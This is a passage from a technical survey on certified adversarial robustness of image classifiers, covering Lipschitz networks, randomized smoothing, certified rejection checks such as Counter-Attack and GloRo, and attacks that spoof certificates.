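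With L2 distance, each layer has a constant of $\sqrt{2}$ and the product is 2. The certified radius is 0.25, the same as the true distance. The two are equal because the first layer's weight matrix is a rotation multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$, so it stretches every direction equally. Rotations and reflections have orthogonal matrices, which leave L2 lengths unchanged. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks from such matrices and other operations that never increase L2 distance. One run of the model then gives both a label and a certificate, with no search. However, this works only for networks designed this way, and the restriction reduces their accuracy on natural images.

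### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internal structure. It builds a new classifier $g$ that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and outputs the label the original model $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_i \Pr\big[f(x + \eta) = i\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top label has probability at least $p > 0.5$, the label of $g$ cannot change within an L2 radius of

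$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. Raising $p$ to 0.99 gives 1.16.

This is the same formula that Ford and colleagues used for the distance to a flat boundary, with $p = 1 - \mu$. It holds for an ordinary classifier only if the boundary is flat, but the certificate for a smoothed classifier holds whatever the boundary's shape, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Among all models that give the top label to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary loses that majority after the smallest move.

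The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network. The verifier labels many noisy copies and uses a statistical lower bound on $p$. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and allowed at most a 0.1% chance that the bound was wrong for each certificate. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p$ is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.81\sigma$.

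The certificate applies only to $g$, and $f$ may still have an adversarial example right next to $x$. If the misclassified region is small, few noisy copies land in it, so it barely affects the majority vote. Each prediction from $g$ requires many runs of $f$, and the procedure may abstain when the vote is too close.

Because smoothing needs only the model's labels, it works on much larger networks than exact methods. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes one common form, denoised smoothing, in which a diffusion model removes the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image. The ImageNet system in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) combines a 552-million-parameter denoiser with an 87-million-parameter classifier.

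### Training a network so that a verifier can certify it

A model can resist every known attack and still be almost impossible to certify. Melis and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with networks of the same architecture trained for certification. All tests used L-infinity perturbations. AutoAttack accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when attacked with AutoAttack.

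| Dataset and radius | Training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | For certification | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | For certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The figures of about 0% come from only ten images per network, none of which α,β-CROWN could verify within 1,000 seconds. A network with a true rate of 20% would produce that result about one time in ten, so the real rates could be well above zero, though they are probably still far below the AutoAttack accuracy.

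Adversarial training lowers the loss at points an attack finds, but does nothing to keep the verifier's bounds tight. Training for certification adds a second loss, calculated from the worst margin that interval bounds allow:

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

In the version by Melis and colleagues, the first term trains the network to match the output of an adversarially trained teacher, even when the network's own input has been attacked. The second term pushes the network towards weights for which interval bounds are reasonably accurate. Training on interval bounds alone restricts the network too much. At 2/255, it gave 67.49% natural accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy.

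Melis and colleagues note that training with tighter bounds consistently gives worse results than training with looser interval bounds. One explanation is that tighter bounds change less smoothly as the weights change, which makes the loss harder to minimise. The best methods therefore train with loose bounds and verify with tight ones.

Smoothing needs special training too, because ordinary models perform badly on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier smoothing methods for L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, smoothing an ordinarily trained model with uniform noise certified 10.2% of images, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. Training on noisy images raised this to 69.8%.

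### Estimates that are not certificates

CLEVER, the measure Zhao and colleagues used to compare natural and adversarial images, resembles a Lipschitz certificate but does not guarantee robustness. Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018. It samples points around the input, measures how steeply the margin changes at each, and uses extreme value theory to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. The score is the margin divided by this estimate. If the true steepest slope is greater than the estimate, the score overstates the safe distance.

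Ian Goodfellow criticised CLEVER later that year. CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the distance to the boundary because attacks tend to overestimate that distance. Goodfellow argued that an estimated lower bound gives no security guarantee, and that misleading gradients can make CLEVER overestimate the distance too. For example, on the model that rounds its input to the nearest 0.1, CLEVER would measure a slope of zero and find no limit on the safe distance, although the boundary is only 0.25 away.

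Weng and colleagues replied that their theory applies to models whose scores change at a limited rate and so cannot jump in this way. They also said that CLEVER was meant for designers who have full access to the model and can compute gradients from its formulas. They later extended it with surrogate gradients to handle steps such as rounding. This addresses that example but not the broader objection, because random samples can still miss a small region where the margin falls steeply.

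CLEVER isn't necessarily faster than a proof either. Zhao and colleagues needed more than 1,000 seconds for each CIFAR-10 estimate on an older graphics card, while verification studies now typically allow 1,000 seconds for a complete search.

Other sampling methods estimate the share of randomly perturbed inputs that keep their label. One is RoMA, which Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) used in *Towards Robust LLMs*. On six small networks where the share could be counted exactly, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of it. RoMA took at most about 15 minutes on aircraft networks for which the exact count had not finished after 24 hours.

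They then applied it to two language models, both versions of BERT with 110 million parameters, that classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each sentence, they replaced words with similar ones to create up to 1,000 variants. On average, 97.18% of variants kept the correct label in one model and 96.60% in the other.

These figures help predict the effect of accidental changes, but they are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker needs only one variant that works. If 999 of a sentence's 1,000 variants keep their label, the score is 99.9%, but the model isn't locally robust at that sentence. Randomized smoothing also counts labels under random changes, but it can turn the count into a worst-case guarantee because the model's output is the majority vote, and a small change to the input can change the vote only by a limited amount.

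### Accuracy, scale and time in 2026

The table gives some of the highest certified accuracies in recent comparisons. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. An L2 radius of 36/255 is about 0.14.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Branch and bound |
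| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% | Lipschitz network |
| Tiny ImageNet | L-infinity, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | Branch and bound |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Lipschitz network |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Lipschitz network |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Lipschitz network |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Lipschitz network |

In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used smoothing to certify 71% of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, combining a ready-made denoiser with a ready-made classifier. That is a higher percentage than the best Lipschitz result in the table, at more than three times the radius. However, the guarantee is probabilistic, and each certificate requires running the model many times.

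Certified accuracy remains far below the accuracy that models keep under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 40.4%, compared with 73.71% under attack for the leading model on RobustBench. The RobustBench figure could fall if someone finds a better attack, whereas the certified figure is a lower limit. Part of the gap comes from the restrictions that certification places on a network, and part from verifiers failing to certify inputs at which the model is robust.

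Lipschitz networks have scaled up the most. Most earlier ones had no more than 32 million parameters, while the largest by Hu and colleagues has two billion. Going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 from 21.1% to 22.4%.

Networks certified by branch and bound are much smaller. The 2026 competition included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 100 seconds allowed per image. Its vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly. Parameter counts can be misleading, though. One set of networks had up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Another task used VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but in some of its problems the attacker could change only one pixel.

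*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams, and the field grew to 13 ranked tools in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN came first, and Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. The scoring discouraged guessing by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

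The time needed to certify one input varies widely. A Lipschitz network needs a single run, and smoothing may need 100,000. With branch and bound, some inputs take one quick calculation of the bounds and others exceed any practical limit. The competition report describes a test in which α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 images on each of six networks trained for certification, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or about 5%. At the full time limit, those cases alone would have taken about 35 days of computing.

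A larger network can have lower certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, widening the network raised natural accuracy from 83.54% to 85.37% but reduced certified accuracy from 66.04% to 60.28%. The share of images the verifier could not decide in time rose from 6.58% to 14.33%, which is more than enough to account for the drop, so the wider network may be at least as robust as the narrower one.

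## Using certification to accept or reject each input

Designers can use verification to accept or reject inputs as they arrive. A certified check accepts an input only if the model has a certificate at that input for a chosen check radius $r$, and rejects everything else. The check doesn't test whether anyone altered the input, but it still blocks attacks, because a tampered input with a changed label always has a differently labelled original nearby.

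### Counter-Attack

In 2023, Marro and Lombardi proposed a check of this kind, called Counter-Attack. It runs an exact attack on each incoming input $x$ to find $a(x)$, the nearest point with a different label, and compares the distance with the check radius:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \|a(x) - x\|_p > r \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They presented it as a proof of concept and suggested passing rejected inputs to a slower but more robust model, such as a person.

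The check guarantees that an attacker who moves an input by at most $r$ cannot get a changed label accepted. Suppose the attacker moves $x$ to $x'$, with $\|x' - x\|_p \le r$ and $f(x') \ne f(x)$. Distance is symmetric, so $x$ also lies within $r$ of $x'$. Since its label differs, $x$ is a counterexample to local robustness at $x'$. An exact attack starting from $x'$ finds a counterexample at least as close as $x$, so the check rejects $x'$.

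This proof holds regardless of how the attacker found $x'$ or how much the attacker knows about the defence. It also doesn't require the original input to pass the check. But the guarantee concerns the model's label for the original, which may be wrong. In that case, the check may accept both the original and altered versions of it with the same wrong label.

The published theorem is worded too broadly, since it states that attacks with a radius "greater than or equal to" the check radius fail. The proof in the appendix covers only changes up to $r$, and under another theorem in the same paper, larger attacks remain possible.

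A check in one norm also gives some protection in others. The L2 size of a change is never smaller than its L-infinity size, so an L-infinity check with radius $r$ also stops L2 changes of up to $r$. An L2 check with radius $r$ stops L-infinity changes of up to $r$ divided by the square root of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 check with radius 0.5 stops L-infinity changes of up to about 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps.

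### Catching changes up to twice the check radius

If the original input also passes the check, the protection extends twice as far. Tramèr proved this as the converse of his theorem about turning detectors into classifiers.

Suppose the check accepts both $x$ and $x'$, which are at most $2r$ apart. Their midpoint is

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + x'),$$

which lies within $r$ of each of them. The model is locally robust at $x$, so $f(m) = f(x)$. It is also locally robust at $x'$, so $f(m) = f(x')$. The two labels must therefore be the same, and the check rejects any $x'$ within $2r$ that has a different label.

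Tramèr states the result for any metric, but the proof requires a midpoint between two inputs, which some metrics lack. If any two different inputs were exactly 1 apart, a check with radius 0.5 would accept every input and miss every label change at distance 1. With the L2 and L-infinity norms, a midpoint always exists, but it may have fractional brightness values, so the verifier has to cover those values too, as verifiers usually do.

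This result means that the check's robust accuracy with detection at an epsilon of $2r$ equals the model's certified accuracy at $r$. A natural input counts as a success at $2r$ if the model classifies it correctly and has a certificate of radius $r$ there. Without the certificate, the check rejects the input, which counts as a failure. For example, the CIFAR-10 network with 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255 gives a check with 40.4% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255.

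### Choosing the radius

On the line, the model classifies inputs below 0 as A and all others as B. The attacker can move an input by up to 0.31. The table shows the results of checks with two different radii.

| Point | History | Model's label | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | natural | A | accepted | rejected |
| −0.02 | natural | A | rejected | rejected |
| 0.15 | tampered, from −0.15 | B | rejected | rejected |
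| 0.29 | tampered, from −0.02 | B | accepted | rejected |

With a radius of 0.2, the check accepts the natural input at −0.3 and rejects the tampered one at 0.15. But it also accepts the tampered input at 0.29. Neither guarantee applies to this input, because the attack moved the original by 0.31, more than the check radius, and the original at −0.02 does not pass the check. A radius of 0.35 rejects the tampered input at 0.29, but it also rejects both natural inputs.

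A designer can therefore set the radius to epsilon, which protects every original, or to half of epsilon, which protects only originals that pass the check. Robust accuracy with detection favours the smaller radius because it counts a rejected natural input as a failure regardless of any later attack. The difference can matter in practice, because an attacker who can choose the starting image may pick one that fails the check and perturb it into an input that passes with a wrong label.

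The radius also determines how easily an attacker can make the system refuse to answer. Suppose the model is locally robust at a natural input $x$ with radius $s$, where $s$ is at least $r$. The check then behaves as follows:

- **It never rejects changes of up to $s - r$.** The neighbourhood of radius $r$ around the altered input lies entirely inside the neighbourhood of radius $s$ around $x$, where the label is constant.
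- **It never accepts a changed label within $s + r$.** On the straight line from $x$ to an accepted $x'$, the label stays constant for a distance $s$ from one end and $r$ from the other. If the whole line is no longer than $s + r$, the two stretches meet and the labels must agree.

For an image with $s = 6/255$ and a check radius of 2/255, no change of up to 8/255 can get a different label accepted, and the check still accepts the image after any change of up to 4/255. Raising the check radius to 6/255 prevents accepted label changes up to 12/255, but the check may then reject the image after a very small change.

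In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) proved a bound of this kind for two-class problems and showed that no rule can improve on it in general. They were concerned that most research on detection assumes rejecting a perturbed input has no downside. For example, a self-driving car that refuses to read a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to step in.

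One example is CCAT, a detector that rejects inputs on which a specially trained model has low confidence. On MNIST, with an L-infinity epsilon of 0.4, it rejected only 1.82% of natural digits and had 75.50% robust accuracy with detection. Yet for 99.30% of test digits, it rejected at least one version perturbed by no more than 0.02. Robust accuracy with detection doesn't count these rejections as errors.

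Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also counting rejections as errors when the perturbation is below some fraction of epsilon, and reporting results for every fraction from 0 to 1. A fraction of 0 gives robust accuracy with detection, and a fraction of 1 gives ordinary robust accuracy, which allows no rejections.

### Where the threshold comes from

Counter-Attack does much the same computation as Attack as Defense, the detector by Zhao and colleagues that rejects inputs that are easy to attack. On the line, a check with radius 0.2 makes the same decisions as a detector that rejects any input whose label changes within 20 steps of 0.01.

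Zhao and colleagues derive the threshold for their z-score rule from sampled inputs. The designer chooses the false positive rate and must then test which attacks get through. The radius of a certified check comes instead from the threat model, which is how far the designer assumes an attacker can move an input. The designer therefore chooses which attacks to stop, but must measure how many natural inputs the check rejects.

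If a model is fragile, with natural inputs close to the decision boundary, the z-score threshold falls. The detector still accepts roughly the chosen share of natural inputs but protects them less. A certified check keeps the same radius, so it rejects more natural inputs.

Overshooting the boundary helps attackers evade Attack as Defense but is less useful against a certified check. Attackers can only reach points within epsilon of the original input, so a check with radius epsilon rejects every point whose label has changed, however far past the boundary it lies.

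### Replacing the exact attack

Exact attacks are too slow for most networks, so a practical check needs a substitute. The kind of substitute determines which mistakes the check can make about local robustness.

| Method | Accepts the input if | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attack | No different label exists within $r$ | None |
| Heuristic attack | The attack finds no different label within $r$ | Accepting an input where the model is not robust |
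| Lower bound on the distance | The bound is greater than $r$ | Rejecting an input where the model is robust |

Marro and Lombardi say the heuristic version has no false positives, meaning that it never rejects an input at which the model is locally robust. It still rejects natural inputs at which the model is not robust, and these would usually count as false positives for a detector.

Both guarantees still hold with lower bounds, because the proofs assume only that the model is locally robust wherever the check accepts, which is true for any sound verifier. However, using lower bounds can lead to extra rejections. In the two-unit network used earlier to compare verification methods, an exact check with radius 0.2 accepts the input $(0.6, 0.5)$, but checks based on interval bounds or unsplit linear bounds would reject it.

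Neither guarantee holds with a heuristic attack alone. The original input is a counterexample near the tampered one, but the attack may not find it.

The methods work well together because a heuristic attack can quickly reject many inputs, a lower bound can quickly accept others, and an exact solver can handle the rest. If the solver runs out of time, the check has to reject the input to keep the guarantee.

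### How far heuristic attacks can be trusted

The lower-bound route may reject too many inputs, so it matters how often heuristic attacks would go wrong. In Marro and Lombardi's comparison with exact L-infinity distances, the heuristic attacks overestimated the distance by only about 2% to 4% on average. The attacks ran with slow, thorough settings on about 2,250 images and nine small networks per dataset. Faster settings did about as well, with average overestimates of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, and took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The thorough attacks and the exact solver together took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

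The errors were also fairly predictable. A straight-line fit to the heuristic distances explained, on average, more than 99% of the variation in the true distances. A defender could use such a fit to correct the estimates and add a safety margin. Marro and Lombardi tried corrections designed to leave only 1% of estimates too high. On held-out images, between 0.9% and 1.3% were too high in 35 of the 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and 4.1% in the remaining one.

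A heuristic check might be less accurate than this in use. The networks were tiny, and the CIFAR-10 ones classified at most 56% of images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out images for which the solver could not confirm the exact distance, on average 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. Heuristic attacks may do worse on those images.

Adversarial training made the estimates less accurate for all six network designs. On one MNIST design, the average overestimate with thorough settings rose from 4.52% to 8.76%. This is a problem for defenders because adversarial training is a standard way to make a model more robust, which reduces the number of natural inputs a check rejects.

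The most serious limitation is that all the images were natural. If a correction fails for 1% of natural images, an attacker may succeed more often than that, because the attacker can search the whole neighbourhood of an image for a mislabelled point whose distance to the boundary the defender's attacks overestimate, and needs only one. The attacker can also run the defender's attacks on each candidate to see whether it would pass. Marro and Lombardi caution that their results may not hold for other input distributions or other defended models. Testing a heuristic check properly would require adaptive attacks on the check itself.

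### Is the check harder to evade than to run?

Even an exact check can fail if the attacker moves an input further than the guarantees cover. Marro and Lombardi asked how hard such an attack is to compute. Their answer uses NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can verify quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Finding an adversarial example for a ReLU network is NP-hard. The proof builds networks that represent logical formulas. The attack starts at a point where every input value is 0.5 and may change each value by up to 0.5. A value above 0.5 stands for "true" and any other value for "false". The network gives one label to the starting point and the other to any point that makes the formula true. Finding an adversarial example is then the same as finding values that make the formula true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.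 An exact check has to solve problems of this kind for every input.

Evading the check is a problem with two layers. For an attack radius $\varepsilon'$ larger than $r$, the attacker needs an $x'$ such that

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon', \quad f(x') \ne f(x), \quad\text{and}\quad f(x'') = f(x') \;\text{ for every } x'' \text{ with } \|x'' - x'\|_p \le r.$$

The attacker must find a point and also make sure that no point around it has a different label. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is among the hardest problems at that level. The second level contains problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in a single step.

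Training a robust network has the same two-layer structure, since the defender needs weights that work for every perturbation. Marro and Lombardi proved that this is also a second-level problem, even for a single input. A defender who relies on training therefore has a harder problem than the attacker in the worst case. Counter-Attack instead gives the defender the NP-hard problem and the attacker the second-level one.

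The advantage depends on second-level problems being harder than NP problems, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. If P equals NP, both problems have efficient solutions. The results also don't establish how long either task takes. In particular, NP-hardness doesn't imply that an exact check needs exponential time.

Worst-case hardness is weak evidence of security because it shows only that some networks and inputs are hard to attack, and the proofs use networks designed to encode formulas. Attacking an undefended ReLU network is also NP-hard, yet PGD regularly fools trained image classifiers in seconds. Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to evade when the attack radius is much larger than the check radius.

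The midpoint argument narrows the result further. If the original passes the check, no evading input exists within $2r$, so the attacker has nothing to compute. In the L-infinity proof, the attack radius is always less than $2r$, and the original always fails the check. The proof therefore does not show how hard it is to compute an evading input more than $2r$ away from an original that passes.

### The cost in rejected natural inputs

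The false positive rate of a certified check is the share of natural inputs for which the verifier finds no certificate. For an ordinary network, that share can be more than half. On Le and Cao's MNIST networks, a check with a radius of 0.007 would have rejected nearly half of the natural digits on average.

In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter computed a convex region containing every activation that a perturbation within a given radius could produce, and tested whether the label could change anywhere in that region. They noted that this test is guaranteed to detect all adversarial examples within the radius but may also flag natural inputs. With an ordinarily trained MNIST network, they could not certify any correctly classified digit, so they trained networks to minimise the worst-case loss over the region.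 One such network had a proven error of less than 5.8% at an L-infinity radius of 0.1, so a check with that radius would reject fewer than 5.8% of natural digits.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the check into the network itself. Their GloRo networks have an extra output for rejection. If the model's top class is $j$, and a change of size $d$ can alter the score for class $i$ by at most $K_i d$, the score for rejection is

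$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\,\big(f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,r\big).$$

The rejection score is another class's current score plus the most that class could gain on the top class within the radius. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3 and both constants are 2. With a radius of 0.4, the rejection score is $3 + 4 \times 0.4 = 4.6$, so the network outputs its top class. With a radius of 0.6, the rejection score is 5.4, so the network rejects the input.

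Rejection is never the correct label during training, so an ordinary training loss penalises the network for rejecting natural inputs and pushes it towards small Lipschitz constants. Leino and colleagues also proved a version of the midpoint result, in which a network with check radius $r$ never gives different labels to two accepted inputs within $2r$ of each other.

The check takes almost no extra time because the constants stay fixed after training. A GloRo network certified the entire CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. A later version of Wong and Kolter's method took about 42 minutes, and randomized smoothing took more than ten hours.

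The table shows how a check would affect natural inputs with GloRo networks and some more recent certified networks. The last column gives the inputs that the model classifies correctly but the check rejects, as a share of all natural inputs.

| Dataset, norm and check radius | Network | Natural accuracy without the check | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2, 0.3 | GloRo | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
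| MNIST, L2, 1.58 | GloRo | 97.0% | 62.8% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 36/255 | GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 36/255 | Recent Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 81.7% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 108/255 | Recent Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 55.8% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 2/255 | Branch and bound | 83.5% | 66.0% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | Recent Lipschitz network | 54.8% | 40.4% | 14.4% |
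| Tiny ImageNet, L2, 36/255 | GloRo | 35.5% | 22.4% | 13.1% |

The full false positive rate is somewhat higher, because the check also rejects some natural inputs that the model misclassifies. For the recent Lipschitz network at 36/255, this rate is between 11.0% and 18.3%. Zhao and colleagues' ensembles rejected 7.6% to 9.8% of natural CIFAR-10 images, which is not much lower. But the certification check guarantees protection only up to an L2 distance of 0.14, or 0.28 if the original input passes.

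Better verification could recover some of the rejected inputs. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the GloRo network's accuracy from 77.0% to 69.2%. At least 7.8 of the 18.6 percentage points are therefore images at which the model isn't robust, and any sound check with that radius would reject them. The remaining 10.8 points may include robust images that the Lipschitz bound was too loose to certify. Leino and colleagues estimated that the tightest possible bound on their constants would raise certified accuracy from 58% to at most about 64%.

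The drop in the last column looks small for L-infinity at 8/255 only because the model has already lost so much accuracy. It classifies 54.8% of natural images correctly, and the check then rejects about a quarter of those.

### Training the model when to abstain

A network can also learn where to reject, without checking each input for local robustness. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, added an "abstain" class to the classifier and adapted interval bounds to certify the combined system. For a natural input $x$ with true class $y$, the certificate must show that for every wrong class $k$,

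$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon}\; \max\big(f_y(x') - f_k(x'),\; f_\bot(x') - f_k(x')\big) \ge 0.$$

At every point in the neighbourhood, either the true class or the abstain class must score at least as high as $k$. This is easier to satisfy than ordinary certification, because the network may abstain where it can't classify correctly.

Here, researchers compute the certificate in advance for test inputs whose true class they know, which gives a guaranteed success rate on that test set. In use, the network runs once and either gives a label or abstains. The label comes without a proof for that input, whereas a certified check proves local robustness for every input it accepts.

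On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues proved an error rate below 63.63% at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255 and below 67.92% at 16/255. The corresponding error rates on natural images were 55.6% and 66.37%. Their method did better than interval bounds alone, especially at large epsilons.

This specialised training gained little over a simple check. Tramèr calculated that a detector built with his midpoint construction from the best certified classifier of the time would have a provable error within 3% of the specially trained detector's. Classifiers have since improved, and a check based on the recent Lipschitz network has a provable error of 59.6% at 16/255, more than eight percentage points below the 2021 detector's.

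Adding more abstain classes can help. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) reasoned that adversarial examples may be too varied for one class to capture. Simply adding classes didn't work well, because several of them learned to catch the same examples. On CIFAR-10, a shallow network did best with four abstain classes and worse with ten than with one. They then added a penalty for abstain classes that went mostly unused. With this penalty, using multiple abstain classes raised certified accuracy by more than five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and two on MNIST compared with using one.

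Error rates for these detectors can be misleading because the certification condition allows the network to abstain on natural inputs. On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.4, Baharlouei and colleagues report that the single-class detector had a 4.74% error rate on natural digits, but PGD succeeded on only 4.15%. An attack can always leave a misclassified digit unchanged, so it should succeed at least as often as the model gives a wrong label. The lower figure suggests that some of the natural errors were abstentions, which count against the detector on natural digits but not under attack. Robust accuracy with detection counts them as failures in both cases.

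## What a certificate leaves open and where detection still helps

A certified check rejects any input whose label an attacker has changed by moving the input no further than the check radius. Wrong labels can still get through in several ways, and some systems are too large for such a check.

### A constant label can be wrong

A certificate shows that the model's label stays the same around an input, whether or not that label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that researchers often present the certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but it is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. If the original input is already adversarial, the model may label that nearest input correctly. The difference rarely matters in academic tests, where researchers know the true class, but that information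 isn't available to a deployed system.

Their extreme case is a smoothed classifier that outputs the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. This classifier is useless, but the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of about $0.67\sigma$.

They worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other security measures, and they call the likely result security theatre. They accept the reply that an incomplete improvement is still an improvement, but expect people to overestimate the protection. This objection is mainly about how people describe certificates and doesn't dispute the mathematics.

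The guarantee also means that if a check accepts a tampered input with a wrong label, either the model already gave the original input that same wrong label, or the attacker moved the input further than the check radius. Ordinary accuracy tests measure how often the model mislabels untampered inputs.

Certificates can also help attackers. An attacker who knows the certified radius can move that far in one step without passing over a change of label. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) describes an attack that uses this information, and therefore recommends showing certificates only to trusted users. A check that outputs only a label or a rejection reveals less than one that outputs the radius.

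### Certificates for tampered images

An attacker who exceeds the assumed epsilon can move an input so far into the wrong class that it receives a certificate there. On the line, the tampered input at 0.29 passed the check with radius 0.2 this way. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) does the same with images and calls the certificates "spoofed", although each one is mathematically valid.

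Their Shadow Attack looks for a change $\delta$ that is large in norm but hard to see. For a wrong class $\bar{y}$, it minimises

$$L(x+\delta, \bar{y}) + \lambda_c\, C(\delta) + \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) + \lambda_s\, D(\delta).$$

The first term is low when the model would give $\bar{y}$ a strong certificate. The other three penalise shifts in the average of each colour channel, differences between neighbouring pixels, and differences between the changes to red, green and blue. The attack therefore tends to lighten and darken the image smoothly without altering its colours much.

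Ghiasi and colleagues attacked randomized smoothing by averaging the first term over 400 noisy copies of the image. The less restricted version of the attack found an adversarial example for every test image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. The table shows the average certified L2 radius for natural and attacked images.

| Dataset | Noise $\sigma$ | Natural images | Attacked images |
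|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrongly labelled images had larger certificates than natural ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, they had larger certificates only at the lowest noise level, and the difference was small. The ImageNet attack tried ten of the 999 possible target classes, so trying more might have produced larger certificates.

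They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval bounds. On eight larger networks built for an L-infinity radius of 8/255, an average of 28.8% of natural images received a correct label with a certificate, while 32.7% of attacked images received a wrong label with a certificate. At 2/255, the figures were 46.1% and 50.2%. The paper's text gives the attack's success rate at 2/255 as about 15%, which doesn't match its table.

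These results show that the size of a certificate is not a reliable sign that an image is natural. Cullen and colleagues mention that adversarial examples may have smaller certificates because they tend to lie near a boundary, but they describe this as a heuristic without theoretical support. A detector that relied on it would be using another proxy, and on CIFAR-10 the Shadow Attack reverses the pattern by producing adversarial examples with larger certificates than natural images.

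The results don't contradict the certificates, because the originals lay outside the certified radius. How much the results matter depends on whether people notice the changes. The evidence on this is a set of sample images, and there was no study of human viewers.

A change of norm creates a similar gap. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by a single brightness step, 1/255, gives an L2 distance of about 1.52, so an L2 certificate with radius 1 does not cover even this change. Rotating or shifting the image slightly can produce a much larger L2 distance. Closing the gap requires a proof for the kind of change the attacker can make. Cullen and colleagues point to certificates based on edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions in a sequence, and suggest combining certificates for several threat models. Each added certificate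 takes more computing time, and the combination still covers only the kinds of change its designers anticipated.

### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Most verifiers prove a property of an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions.

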